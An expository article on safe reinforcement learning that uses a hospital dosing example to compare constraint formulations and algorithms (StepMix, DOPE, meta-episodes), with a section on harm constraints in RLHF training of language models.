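
### How fast the violations die out

The table shows how the two strong totals grow with the number of episodes $K$. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

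| Method | Strong violation | Strong regret | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme, 2020 | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Expensive in large tasks |
| Augmented Lagrangian, 2023 | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Needs a policy already known to be safe |
| Regularised primal-dual, 2024 | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | Very slow |
| Two-valued penalty, 2024 | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Needs to know how safe the safest policy is |
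| Regularised with a shrinking margin, 2026 | Nearly constant | $K^{5/6}$ | Very large constant, more lost reward |

A method with a $\sqrt{K}$ bound needs a hundred times as many patients to cut the average violation per patient to a tenth. With a $K^{0.93}$ bound, it needs around a hundred trillion times as many. The 2024 result therefore showed that a strong bound was possible, but it would give a hospital little protection.

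Four of the same researchers had already reached $\sqrt{K}$ in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They added a squared penalty, which penalizes a large excess disproportionately more than a small one. In the drug example, with known costs and a step size of 1, the first two patients get the strong drug and every later patient gets an even coin toss. However, each update requires solving a harder problem than an ordinary Markov decision process. The method also needs a policy that is known to stay below the limit by a known margin. The paper's example is driving a racing car very slowly so that it stays on the track. The method must follow this policy for a preliminary phase, and halving the margin makes that phase about four times as long.

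*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gets the same rate with less computation. Its penalty takes only two values. It is zero if the current policy appears to respect the limit, and otherwise so high that no unsafe policy can score better than the best safe one. With a penalty of 3, always giving the strong drug scores $8 - 3 = 5$, less than the 6 for an even mix. Past caution no longer lowers the penalty for a present violation. To set the high value, the algorithm must know how far below the limit the safest policy stays. If the hospital overestimates this margin, the penalty may be too low.

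Zuo and colleagues returned to regularisation and added a safety margin. With $\tau = 0.1$, the regularised solution for the two drugs exceeded the limit by 0.2. If the hospital lowers its working limit from 2 to 1.8, the solution becomes an even mix, with a true expected cost of 2. Earlier methods also used margins, but those only had to cover the total error across episodes. Under the strong measure, the margin must cover the error in each episode separately.

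The FlexDOME algorithm starts with a large margin and shrinks it in proportion to $k^{-1/6}$, where $k$ is the episode number. The margin shrinks slowly enough to stay larger than the error, so violations eventually stop. The algorithm loses reward as a result, because the margins add up to about $K^{5/6}$ over $K$ episodes.

In simulations with 20 states, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while two earlier primal-dual methods continued to accumulate them. With a fixed limit, it lost slightly more reward than the better of the two. But the simulations used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theorem's margin, which would have made the learner far too cautious. The results show that a shrinking margin can work, but they don't show that the theorem's margin is practical.

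Another measure of progress is the number of episodes the learner needs before its latest policy is within a chosen error of the best safe one. Under the earlier analysis by Müller and colleagues, halving the error took about 16,000 times as many episodes. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this factor to 64, while the best possible factor is 4. The new analysis also covers tasks with too many states to list, provided that a manageable set of features describes them.

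Lu and colleagues report an even lower figure, about 11, but they count policy updates in a task whose values the algorithm can calculate. A hospital that must learn those values from patients can't treat the figure as a number of patients.

### Limits for language models

Companies face the same choice when they train language models. A prompt and the model's answer form an episode with a single step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to get high scores from it. Josef Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness from harm in a 2023 method called Safe RLHF. One model scores how helpful an answer is, $R(x,y)$, and another scores how harmful it is, $C(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. A harm score above zero means that the answer is unsafe. Training maximises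 average helpfulness subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le 0,$$

with a penalty that rises and falls as in other primal-dual methods.

Harm scores can be negative, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If one answer scores −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the average limit, even though half its answers are unsafe. To test this in training, they started with a model whose average was already below the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit made it no safer.

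Their own method, RePO, changes the quantity that training maximises to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[ R(x,y) - \lambda\, [C(x,y)]_+ \right],$$

along with the usual term that keeps the model close to its starting point. In each batch, the algorithm sorts the answers by harm score. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus a penalty. Unlike the penalty in Safe RLHF, this one never falls. It grows with the average excess in each batch until it reaches a cap.

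Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The scores in the first two columns of results come from the same kind of scoring model that guided training. For the last column, GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set of prompts.

| Model | Training | Average harm score | Safe answers | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
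| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, safe answers offset unsafe ones, so its average is far below the limit even though almost a quarter of its answers are unsafe. RePO cut that share by nearly two thirds. Helpfulness scores rose slightly under RePO and fell under Safe RLHF, so RePO didn't achieve this by making the models refuse everything. But GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. The method penalises unsafe answers without ruling them out, and Peng and colleagues think a model with no unsafe answers may be impossible to find.

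RePO is stricter than the strong violation of Efroni and colleagues because it removes the offsets before averaging over the model's random choice of answer. In the drug example, choosing the drug by an even coin toss produces no strong violation, but a rule like RePO's would count a violation of 1 against the hospital for every patient who got the strong drug.

The later *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also penalises only the excess over a limit, but it averages the scores over all prompts before computing the excess. This order changes the penalty for the scores of −10 and +5. They average −2.5, so its rule gives no penalty, while RePO's gives an average excess of 2.5. Pandit and colleagues chose this order because they think a limit on every answer would make training depend on the worst one and become brittle. That objection applies to a hard limit, but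 it has less force against RePO, which averages the excesses, so no single answer decides the result.

Pandit and colleagues reduce the problem differently, by using harm scores from 0 to 1, so a very safe answer can't offset much harm from other answers. If every safe answer scored 0 and every unsafe one 1, a limit of 0.05 on the average score would allow at most one unsafe answer in twenty.

They also found errors in the older harm scores. The Safe RLHF model scored one answer, which told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith, at 0.80, well into the unsafe range, while their own classifier scored it at 0.05. Such errors matter more under a per-answer penalty, since a correct score on another answer can't offset them.

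Another successor, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), keeps the limit on average harm but adds a guarantee that the trained model meets it with high probability. Because the limit applies to expected harm, a model that is almost certain to meet it can still give some users dangerous answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, which makes it possible to control rare, severe harms that an average would hide.

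Training a language model puts different people at risk from those in the hospital. Other programs score the model's answers during training, so an unsafe answer at that stage usually reaches nobody. The harm falls mainly on people who later use the finished model, and for them the share of its answers that are unsafe matters more than the number of violations during training. Offsetting can also leave users with both unsafe answers and needlessly restrictive ones, because the restrictive answers may earn the credit that offsets the unsafe ones.

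### Severe violations in early episodes

In a hospital, it matters how violations are spread across patients, and a strong total doesn't measure this. Suppose a guarantee limits the total violation to 100 over 10,000 patients. The hospital could exceed the safety limit by 0.01 for every patient, or by 5 for each of the first twenty. Both outcomes have the same total, but the second is far worse if the harm from a drug rises steeply with the dose.

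Early patients are also the most likely to be harmed. The algorithm knows least when they arrive, and both Müller and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues start the penalty at zero. The nearly constant bound for FlexDOME doesn't protect these patients either, because its proof assumes the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial run and adds the total to the constant. The length of that run grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode, and for five steps that power is already about two million. A guarantee that rules out violations in every episode has to start from something the hospital already knows is safe.

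## The case for a minimum expected result in every episode

Most hospitals already treat patients by a rule whose results they find acceptable. Li and colleagues use a baseline policy of this kind to guarantee a minimum expected result in every episode. They argue that an episode is a physical whole, such as one robot's walk from a starting point to an end point, so a guarantee for each episode has a physical meaning that a total over many episodes lacks. In a hospital, such a guarantee limits what doctors may do to each patient, however well they treated earlier patients.

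### A budget that nobody can save up

The hospital picks a floor $\gamma$ somewhat below the baseline's value. If $\pi_k$ is the policy for patient $k$, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\, V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) \ge \gamma \ \text{ for every } k \le K \,\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

As before, the probability covers the entire run. The gap between the baseline's value and the floor, $\kappa = V_1^{\pi_b} - \gamma$, is the exploration budget, and each episode has its own. The algorithm must be given the baseline policy and the floor, but it can learn the baseline's value during the run.

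Suppose again that the baseline is worth 10, and that the floor is 9. Under a cumulative guarantee with $\alpha = 0.1$, the hospital would have a shared budget of 100 after 100 baseline patients, and could give the next eleven patients a treatment worth nothing. The per-episode requirement for patient 101 depends only on that patient's value, so the first hundred results can't help to meet it.

Early baseline episodes still provide useful data. Suppose the hospital's estimate of the baseline's value stays at 10, with a confidence interval of half-width $5/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ patients. The lower bound reaches the floor of 9 after 25 patients and 9.5 after 100. The hospital can then show that it has room to lose 0.5 on each patient. More data will raise this margin towards 1, but never above it.

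### How StepMix chooses a policy

Li and colleagues' StepMix algorithm sets how far to depart from the baseline before each episode. It first estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes. Then, working backwards from the last step, it calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of every action in every state. The optimistic policy takes the action with the highest upper bound. The bounds are tighter for actions after which the patient's prospects vary little.

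Next, StepMix builds $H+1$ candidate policies. Each follows the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, and StepMix calculates a lower bound $L_h$ on its value. For a treatment with three periods, the candidates might look like this:

| $h$ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Lower bound $L_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | 9.8 |
| 2 | Baseline | Baseline | Optimistic | 9.4 |
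| 1 | Baseline | Optimistic | Optimistic | 8.4 |
| 0 | Optimistic | Optimistic | Optimistic | 5.0 |

StepMix looks for the smallest $h$ whose lower bound reaches the floor, which is 2 here. The candidate with $h = 1$ would teach the hospital more, but its lower bound is too low. StepMix therefore mixes the two and gives the bolder candidate the weight

$$\rho = \frac{L_h - \gamma}{L_h - L_{h-1}} = \frac{9.4 - 9}{9.4 - 8.4} = 0.4 .$$

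The patient gets the baseline dose in the first period and the optimistic policy's dose in the third. In the second period, the hospital uses the optimistic dose with a probability of 40% and the baseline dose otherwise. The expected result is at least $0.6 \times 9.4 + 0.4 \times 8.4 = 9$. The floor applies before this draw, so a patient who draws the optimistic dose may have an expected result of only 8.4. (A variant called EpsMix draws one complete policy for the whole episode instead.)

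The simple average is valid because neighbouring candidates differ at only one step. If the hospital tossed a coin to choose between the baseline and the optimistic policy in each of the three periods, some patients would get an optimistic dose first and baseline doses afterwards. None of the four lower bounds covers that combination.

If no candidate reaches the floor, StepMix uses the baseline, which meets the floor by assumption even though the data can't yet confirm it. If the candidate with $h = 0$ qualifies, the patient gets the optimistic policy throughout.

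Early experiments therefore tend to come near the end of an episode. A bad choice in the last period loses only that period's reward, while one in the first can also leave the patient in a worse state for the other two. As data accumulate, the switch to the optimistic policy comes earlier in the episode. Li and colleagues prove that StepMix needs the baseline or a mixture in only a limited number of episodes. Following the baseline for a few steps and then the best policy is never worse than following the baseline throughout, so with enough data every candidate meets the minimum.

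### Learning the baseline from past records

A hospital may have only records of what its doctors did, without a written rule. Li and colleagues show that StepMix can start from such records if the expected result of the doctors' policy was above the required minimum. An existing algorithm first extracts a cautious policy from the records by choosing the actions with the highest lower bounds on their expected results. StepMix then uses this policy as its baseline.

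The learned baseline may be somewhat worse than what the doctors did. The theorem therefore sets aside half of the doctors' margin above the floor to cover this error, and the other half remains as the exploration budget. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of recorded episodes it requires is

$$n \approx \frac{H^5 S A}{\bar\kappa^2}, \qquad \bar\kappa = \frac{V_1^{\mu} - \gamma}{2},$$

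where $\mu$ is the doctors' policy and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With a floor of 9, $\bar\kappa$ is 0.5 if the doctors' policy is worth 10 and 0.25 if it is worth 9.5, so the less successful hospital needs four times as many records. Treatments with twice as many steps need 32 times as many. The theorem also assumes that the records come from the same environment, so it doesn't cover data from a hospital with different patients.

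### Limits on a separate cost

Some methods for constrained Markov decision processes limit a separate cost in every episode and also start from a known safe policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents one such algorithm, OptPess-LP, which combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about costs.

In the drug example, the limit on expected cost is 2, and the hospital knows the mild drug has an expected cost of 1. OptPess-LP gives everyone the mild drug until its pessimistic estimate of that drug's cost falls below 1.5, halfway between the true cost and the limit. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all policies, including random mixtures, whose pessimistic cost is at most 2. If the pessimistic estimates are 1.4 for the mild drug and 5 for the strong one, it can give the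 strong drug with probability one in six. As the estimates approach the true costs of 1 and 3, this probability rises to one half.

Pessimism about costs discourages the rarely used actions that the learner most needs to try. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, compensates with a large bonus on the rewards of those actions, but Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, found that it still stayed on the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, is also optimistic about transitions, assuming the most favourable probabilities that fit the data. This could make a dangerous policy look safe, so DOPE adds a large enough penalty to the estimated costs to offset the optimism. It follows the baseline until the estimates are good enough for at least one policy to qualify as safe.

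Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a task with three states and on a simulated media player, which had to keep its buffer from emptying while limiting its use of a fast connection. Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP broke the limit, but DOPE learned much faster. The linear programme of Efroni and colleagues, which is optimistic about costs as well, learned fastest but broke the limit repeatedly.

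### Evidence from very small tasks

Li and colleagues tested StepMix on a task with five states, five actions, three steps, and randomly generated rewards and transition probabilities, running each algorithm ten times. With several baselines and floors, StepMix and EpsMix followed the baseline at first, then moved to the best policy without falling below the floor. An algorithm with no constraint also reached the best policy but fell below the floor in early episodes. A higher floor delayed learning, and a better baseline sped it up.

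The comparison with DOPE and OptPess-LP used an even smaller task, with four states, two actions and three steps. Li and colleagues converted the minimum reward into a maximum cost by defining each step's cost as 1 minus its reward. All four algorithms stayed within the limit in all ten runs. DOPE was the first to stop following the baseline, but it explored less efficiently and lost considerably more reward than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never stopped following the baseline, so its results show only that the baseline was safe.

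These tasks are far simpler than treating patients in a hospital. The larger one has 75 combinations of state, action and step, whereas even a crude description of a patient, with five vital signs at three levels each, has 243 states. The baseline also made exploration easier than a fixed treatment protocol would, because it tried every action now and then. It chose actions at random, favouring those with higher true values, which the researchers could calculate because they had built the task. A protocol that always prescribes the same dose provides no data about other doses.

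Li and colleagues also let StepMix learn its baseline from 5,000 recorded episodes in one test and 8,000 in another, and it still worked well. No policy in this task can be worth more than 3, and the floor was 2.2, so the theorem's formula gives at least 38,000 episodes, even without its constants. Fewer may be enough in practice. The 8,000 episodes gave StepMix a better starting baseline, but they also came from a better policy, so the comparison can't separate the effects of quantity and quality.

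The same kind of guarantee has been harder to achieve on physical machines, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample models of the machine that fit the data and look for a policy whose expected cost stays below the limit in all of them. They report safe learning in simulation and on real robots. Their theorem may require a very large number of models, and in practice they use far fewer, so the success on robots does not directly test the formal guarantee.

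### Starting without a safe policy

All these methods need some safe policy to start from. Vignola and colleagues, for instance, assume that at least one policy is safe under every model the agent initially considers plausible, based on past data or a simulator. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that without further assumptions, no algorithm can both achieve sublinear regret and respect the limit in every episode, even when each episode is a single choice.

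They get around this by letting the learner break the limits during an initial phase. One part of the algorithm looks for policies with low costs, and another directs it to whichever limit it is breaking most. The phase ends when the costs so far are far enough below the limits to rule out luck. A random choice among the policies tried so far then becomes the safe baseline. The length of this phase doesn't depend on how many episodes follow, but halving the safest policy's margin below the limits multiplies the bound on that length by 16.

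*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to tasks with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. If the learner knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can measure them by using that policy for a while, without breaking the limit. If it knows no safe policy, it may break the limit during an estimation phase, but with high probability every later policy is safe.

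Halving the margin now only quadruples the bound on the phase's length, but for a task the size of StepMix's larger one, with a margin of 1, the bound is still about 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof allows the largest possible violation in each of these episodes. A hospital using this method would make treatment safe for later patients by experimenting on earlier ones with no limit on the risk.

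*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), from the same month, avoids such a phase by assuming that the learner knows a safe policy, even one barely below the limit. The learner uses this policy as a baseline while it searches for a safer one. Suppose the limit is 2, the known policy has an expected cost of 1.9, and the pessimistic estimate for a new policy is 3. The learner can choose the new policy with probability 1/11, because the pessimistic estimate of the expected cost before the draw is then exactly 2. If it finds a baseline with an expected cost of 1, it can use the new policy half the time. The search ends once the baseline's margin below the limit is at least half the largest possible margin, and with high probability no episode breaks the limit during the search. For a hospital with an acceptable but mediocre protocol,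 this is better than an estimation phase without protection.

### Harm within an episode

The main objection to a floor on the expected total is that gains in some steps of an episode can still offset losses in others. Suppose the baseline yields expected rewards of 4, 3 and 3 over three periods, and a new policy yields 0, 4.5 and 4.5. The new policy's total of 9 meets the floor, although the patient fares much worse in the first period.

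This offsetting is easier to defend than offsetting between patients, because the person who bears the early loss also receives the later gain. Many people accept an operation that leaves them weak for a week if they expect to be healthier afterwards. A rule that no period may be worse than under the usual treatment would forbid such an operation. But the defence works only if the reward counts everything that matters to the patient. If an early collapse causes lasting damage that the reward doesn't record, good results later won't make up for it.

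One remedy is to add limits for individual steps. The method of Li, Shu and colleagues can do this by counting a cost only at the step in question. For example, expected costs of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 over three steps would meet a limit of 1.2 on the total but break a limit of 0.4 on the first step. Because these limits still apply to expected costs, they average over patients who may be in very different states by the step in question.

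A floor on the total has the same weakness, because the hospital calculates the expected result at the start of the episode. Li and colleagues assume all episodes start in the same state. Liu and colleagues' limit allows different starting states but averages over them, so low costs for mild cases can offset high costs for severe ones.

Even patients who start in the same state soon differ. Suppose one patient in eight deteriorates after the first dose, and the usual treatment is still worth 8 to such a patient. If the hospital gives these patients an experimental treatment worth nothing and treats everyone else as usual, the expected value on admission falls by $8/8 = 1$, from 10 to 9. Every patient's expected value on admission still meets the floor, but the whole loss falls on the patients who deteriorate, and the doctors know who they are before starting the experimental treatment.

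## The case for limiting the loss at every step against current knowledge

If a hospital guarantees only a minimum expected result at admission, it can still place the whole loss on the patients who later deteriorate. Preventing this requires measuring the loss from the patient's state when the doctors choose the next dose, as Xu and colleagues do. Under their rule, the decisions made for any one patient may not add up to a result much worse than the hospital already knows how to achieve. *Mind the Gap*, an early version of their work, describes the aim as spreading exploration out so that the agent avoids actions significantly worse than those it currently knows to be good.

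### The reward deficit

The algorithm uses all the data collected so far to estimate a cautious baseline policy, $\hat\pi_k$, for patient $k$. The constraint is that, with high probability,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} \max\left\{ V_j^{\hat\pi_k}(s_{k,j}) - Q_j^{\hat\pi_k}(s_{k,j},a_{k,j}),\; 0 \right\} \;\le\; \eta \quad \text{for every episode } k \text{ and every step } h.$$

Here $s_{k,j}$ is the patient's state at step $j$, and $a_{k,j}$ is the dose the patient gets. As before, $V-Q$ is the expected loss from giving this dose now and following the baseline afterwards. The sum is the patient's reward deficit so far. The exploration budget $\eta$ applies to one episode. Every patient starts with a deficit of zero, and unused budget does not carry over to the next patient.

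The per-step limit forbids a choice that the floor on the value at admission allowed. Giving a worthless treatment to the one patient in eight who deteriorates lowers the value at admission by only 1. Once a patient has deteriorated, the same treatment means a loss of 8, which exceeds the budget of 1.

The maximum in the formula counts every gain as zero. Suppose one dose is worse than the baseline's by 2 and the next is better by 2. The deficit reaches 2 after the first dose, exceeding a budget of 1, and stays there, whereas without the maximum it would return to 0 after the second dose. Because the deficit can never fall during an episode, a bound on its final value also bounds it at every step.

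There is a good argument for refusing the offset. If the second dose would have worked just as well without the first, the patient could have had the gain and skipped the loss. The argument fails for treatments that work only in combination. In the previous section's example, the baseline yields 4, 3 and 3 over three periods and a new policy yields 0, 4.5 and 4.5. Suppose the later gains need all three new doses, so that a patient who returns to the baseline after any of them gets the usual 3 in each remaining period:

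| Period | $V$ (baseline from now on) | $Q$ (new dose, then baseline) | $V-Q$ | Counts towards the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 4 |

The new policy costs the patient only 1 overall, but its deficit is 4. With $\eta = 1$ the hospital could never try it.

But if the first new dose alone produces the later gains, the patient gets 4.5 in each later period under ordinary care. $Q$ is then 9 and the deficit is 1, just within the budget. So the rule allows an operation that leaves a patient weak for a week if ordinary aftercare is enough to bring the benefit. The rule compares prospects at each step, so a bad period counts as a loss only if the rest of the episode isn't expected to make up for it.

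The middle column of differences adds up to 1, exactly the overall loss, and this is no accident. $Q$ consists of the reward at the current step plus the expected $V$ at the next one. When one adds up $V-Q$ along an episode, each later $V$ therefore cancels on average, which leaves

$$V_1^{\hat\pi_k}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( V_h^{\hat\pi_k}(s_h) - Q_h^{\hat\pi_k}(s_h,a_h)\right)\right],$$

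where $\pi_k$ is the policy that the hospital actually uses. Turning the negative terms into zeros can only raise the sum. If the deficit never exceeds $\eta$, the patient's expected result on admission is therefore within $\eta$ of the baseline's. The per-step guarantee implies a per-episode one against the same baseline, but the reverse is false, as the patients who deteriorate show.

### A baseline that changes with the data

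Li and colleagues fix their floor at the start. If the usual treatment is worth 10 and the floor is 9, the thousandth patient may still get a treatment worth 9, even if the hospital has since found one worth 12. That patient loses 3 compared with the best treatment the hospital knows. Xu and colleagues make the better treatment the new baseline, so later patients may lose at most $\eta$ against it.

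A treatment has to be well documented before this happens, because the cautious policy ranks treatments by the lower ends of their confidence intervals. In the first section's example, 100 patients have had the standard drug, and its interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8. If the new drug's observed recovery rate settles at 0.8, the lower end of its interval after $N$ patients is $0.8 - 1/\sqrt{N}$, which reaches 0.6 with the 25th patient. Once the lower end passes 0.6, the new drug is the baseline. If the true recovery rates are 0.8 for the new drug and 0.7 for the standard drug, a patient who then gets the standard drug has a deficit of 0.1.

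The same ranking can make the baseline worse than the rule it replaces. Say the hospital's records cover 100 patients on a drug with a recovery rate of 0.7 and 500 on another with a rate of 0.65. The lower ends are 0.6 and about 0.605, so the cautious policy prescribes the second drug. Its patients' recovery rate is 0.05 lower than it would be on the better drug, but their deficit is zero because the hospital has given them what the baseline prescribes. "Known to be good" here means good according to the data, so a treatment with a long record has an advantage.

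The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the data at the start. The title of the preprint *Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that the agent is meant to begin with past records and go on learning from live decisions. Staying close to current knowledge protects the first patient well if those records are rich. If there are hardly any, the first baseline may be poor, and limiting the loss against it then offers little protection. A fixed floor doesn't have this weakness, but the hospital then needs a policy that it knows to be above the floor.

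### Why spending the budget from the start fails

The obvious algorithm would treat patients under the optimistic policy until the budget runs out, then switch to the baseline. It would respect the constraint but might never find the best treatment.

Suppose a course of treatment has 20 periods of four hours each, the budget is 1, and the optimistic policy follows a promising new sequence of doses. Each early dose loses 0.3 against the baseline. The potential benefit comes in the sixth period, when the sequence should bring patients into a state that no patient has been in before. After three doses the deficit is 0.9. A fourth would exceed the budget, so the hospital returns to the baseline, and the next patient goes through the same three doses.

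Treating more patients doesn't help. The hospital soon knows exactly what the first three doses do, but its optimism is about the sixth period, which no patient reaches, so no result ever corrects it. The optimistic policy keeps choosing the same opening, and each patient loses 0.9 while the hospital learns nothing new. The hospital never finds out whether the sequence really is better.

Patients on the baseline reach the later periods, but they produce data only about the doses the baseline prescribes there. To learn how fast to withdraw a drug from a patient who has been stable for two days, for example, someone would have to try a rate different from the baseline's at that point.

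StepMix, by contrast, explores late in the episode first. Xu and colleagues also want the timing of exploration to vary between episodes, but they use a different method.

### One exploratory run shared among several patients

Their algorithm explores with the optimistic policy as long as the budget allows. The hospital can't observe the true deficits, so the algorithm uses estimates and stops using the optimistic policy once the estimated total passes $\eta/2$. Suppose $\eta = 1$, so the threshold is 0.5, and the first three optimistic doses have estimated deficits of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. After two doses the total is 0.4, so exploration continues. The third dose brings it to 0.7, and the algorithm switches to the baseline for the rest of the episode.

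Even with the third dose included, the patient is within the budget of 1. The total deficit is at most 0.5 before the dose that crosses the 0.5 threshold, so if no single dose adds more than 0.5, the total can't exceed 1. After the switch to the baseline, the deficit stops growing because it is measured against the baseline. The override can happen in the middle of a treatment, which isn't possible in CUCB-VI, the cumulative method of Garcelon and colleagues.

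The algorithm then records the state in which exploration stopped. In a later episode it resumes the optimistic policy from that state, with a new patient who has a fresh budget. It joins such pieces until they make up one full exploratory run, which Xu and colleagues call a meta-episode. A run of six doses might go like this:

| | Before exploration | Exploratory doses | Estimated deficits | Total for the patient |
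|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | Nothing | First, second and third | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Later patient | Baseline until the recorded state | Fourth, fifth and sixth | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6 |

The whole run has a deficit of 1.3, which would exceed one patient's budget, but here it is split between two patients, and neither has a deficit above 0.7. The hospital also gets data on the fourth, fifth and sixth doses, which the obvious algorithm never reaches.

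The Markov property justifies joining the pieces. If the state contains everything that affects what comes next, a second patient in the same state can stand in for the first from that point on. This is a strong assumption in medicine. Two patients with the same blood pressure and laboratory values may differ in unmeasured ways, and here one has just had three experimental doses while the other has had ordinary care. If those doses have an effect that the recorded state leaves out, the joined run describes a treatment that no patient received.

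### A limit on the cost of a single step

One of the proof's two assumptions is that no single exploratory step adds more than $\eta/2$ to the total loss. Without it, a patient whose loss is already 0.4, against a limit of 1, could get a dose that adds 0.7 and end up at 1.1.

This assumption is reasonable when individual decisions matter little and only their accumulation does harm, but it fails when a single dose can be fatal. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, and a patient has a 0.7 chance of recovery under the baseline, then a lethal dose has a deficit of 0.7. The assumption therefore requires $\eta$ to be at least 1.4. A budget that large would permit the lethal dose, so satisfying the assumption in such a task makes the guarantee useless.

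A hospital could instead remove the dangerous doses from the list before learning starts. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, has a similar restriction. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics by the system's developers, explains that the system could choose only among decisions that doctors had made relatively often. This makes a catastrophic single step less likely, though a dose that is common among patients in a given state may still be wrong for some of them. It also gives up some of the benefit of exploration, because the system cannot choose a treatment that doctors hardly ever use, even if it is the best one.

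Milder versions of the assumption are nearly universal. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that bandit algorithms usually assume bounded rewards, which limits the loss from one bad choice and lets the learner try every action. The paper studies a setting where a single action may cause unlimited loss and no expert is available to advise, but the learner may decline to act. A cautious algorithm still achieves sublinear regret there for any fixed distribution of situations. Xu and colleagues make a much stronger assumption than boundedness, that the worst step uses at most half of one patient's budget.

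### Getting back to where exploration stopped

The other assumption is that any policy, from any state, reaches any other state within $H/2$ steps on average. This ensures that a later patient reaches the state where the earlier exploration ended. With that average, at least half of all patients get there within $H$ steps, so the hospital seldom waits long for one who does.

The word "any" makes this assumption very demanding. The hospital follows the baseline while a patient is on the way to the recorded state, and nobody designed the baseline to lead there. In the earlier example, patients reach the promising state only by taking several new doses that incur losses. The baseline doesn't include those doses, so no patient following it would come near that state. The assumption rules out this situation, in which shared runs would be most useful and hardest to continue.

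Other work on exploration makes a similar but weaker assumption. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a task ergodic if some policy leads from each state to every other, so that, informally, an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. They say researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although it "rarely holds in interesting practical problems". For example, a helicopter that has crashed can't take off again. Garcelon and colleagues define the "worst-case diameter" as the longest average time that any policy needs to get from one state to another. Their main algorithm, for tasks that never restart, requires this number to be finite. Xu and colleagues require it to be at most half the length of an episode.

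Death violates the assumption, because the time to reach any other state from it is infinite. In the AI Clinician's model, death and discharge are both absorbing states, which a simulated patient never leaves. Komorowski and colleagues report a mortality of 22.5% in their data.

The sepsis simulation that Xu and colleagues use would violate the assumption even if nobody died. It has 750 states and episodes of 20 steps, so every state would have to be reachable within 10 steps on average. But a patient can be in only one state at a time, so even a path that never repeated a state would take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 749 steps to reach the other 749 states, an average of 375. The assumption therefore fails in any task with more states than steps per episode, including the test task for StepMix, which has five states and three steps.

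This doesn't remove the protection for patients. The argument for the switch at $\eta/2$ relies on correct estimates and the limit on single steps, not on how quickly patients reach a state. But the learning may fail. If only one patient in a hundred ever reaches the recorded state, the hospital must treat about a hundred patients before it can continue the run, and if the baseline can't reach the state, the run never ends. Xu and colleagues report that the algorithm did learn in the sepsis simulation, so useful progress doesn't seem to require the assumption, but their theorem can't explain why the algorithm learned there.

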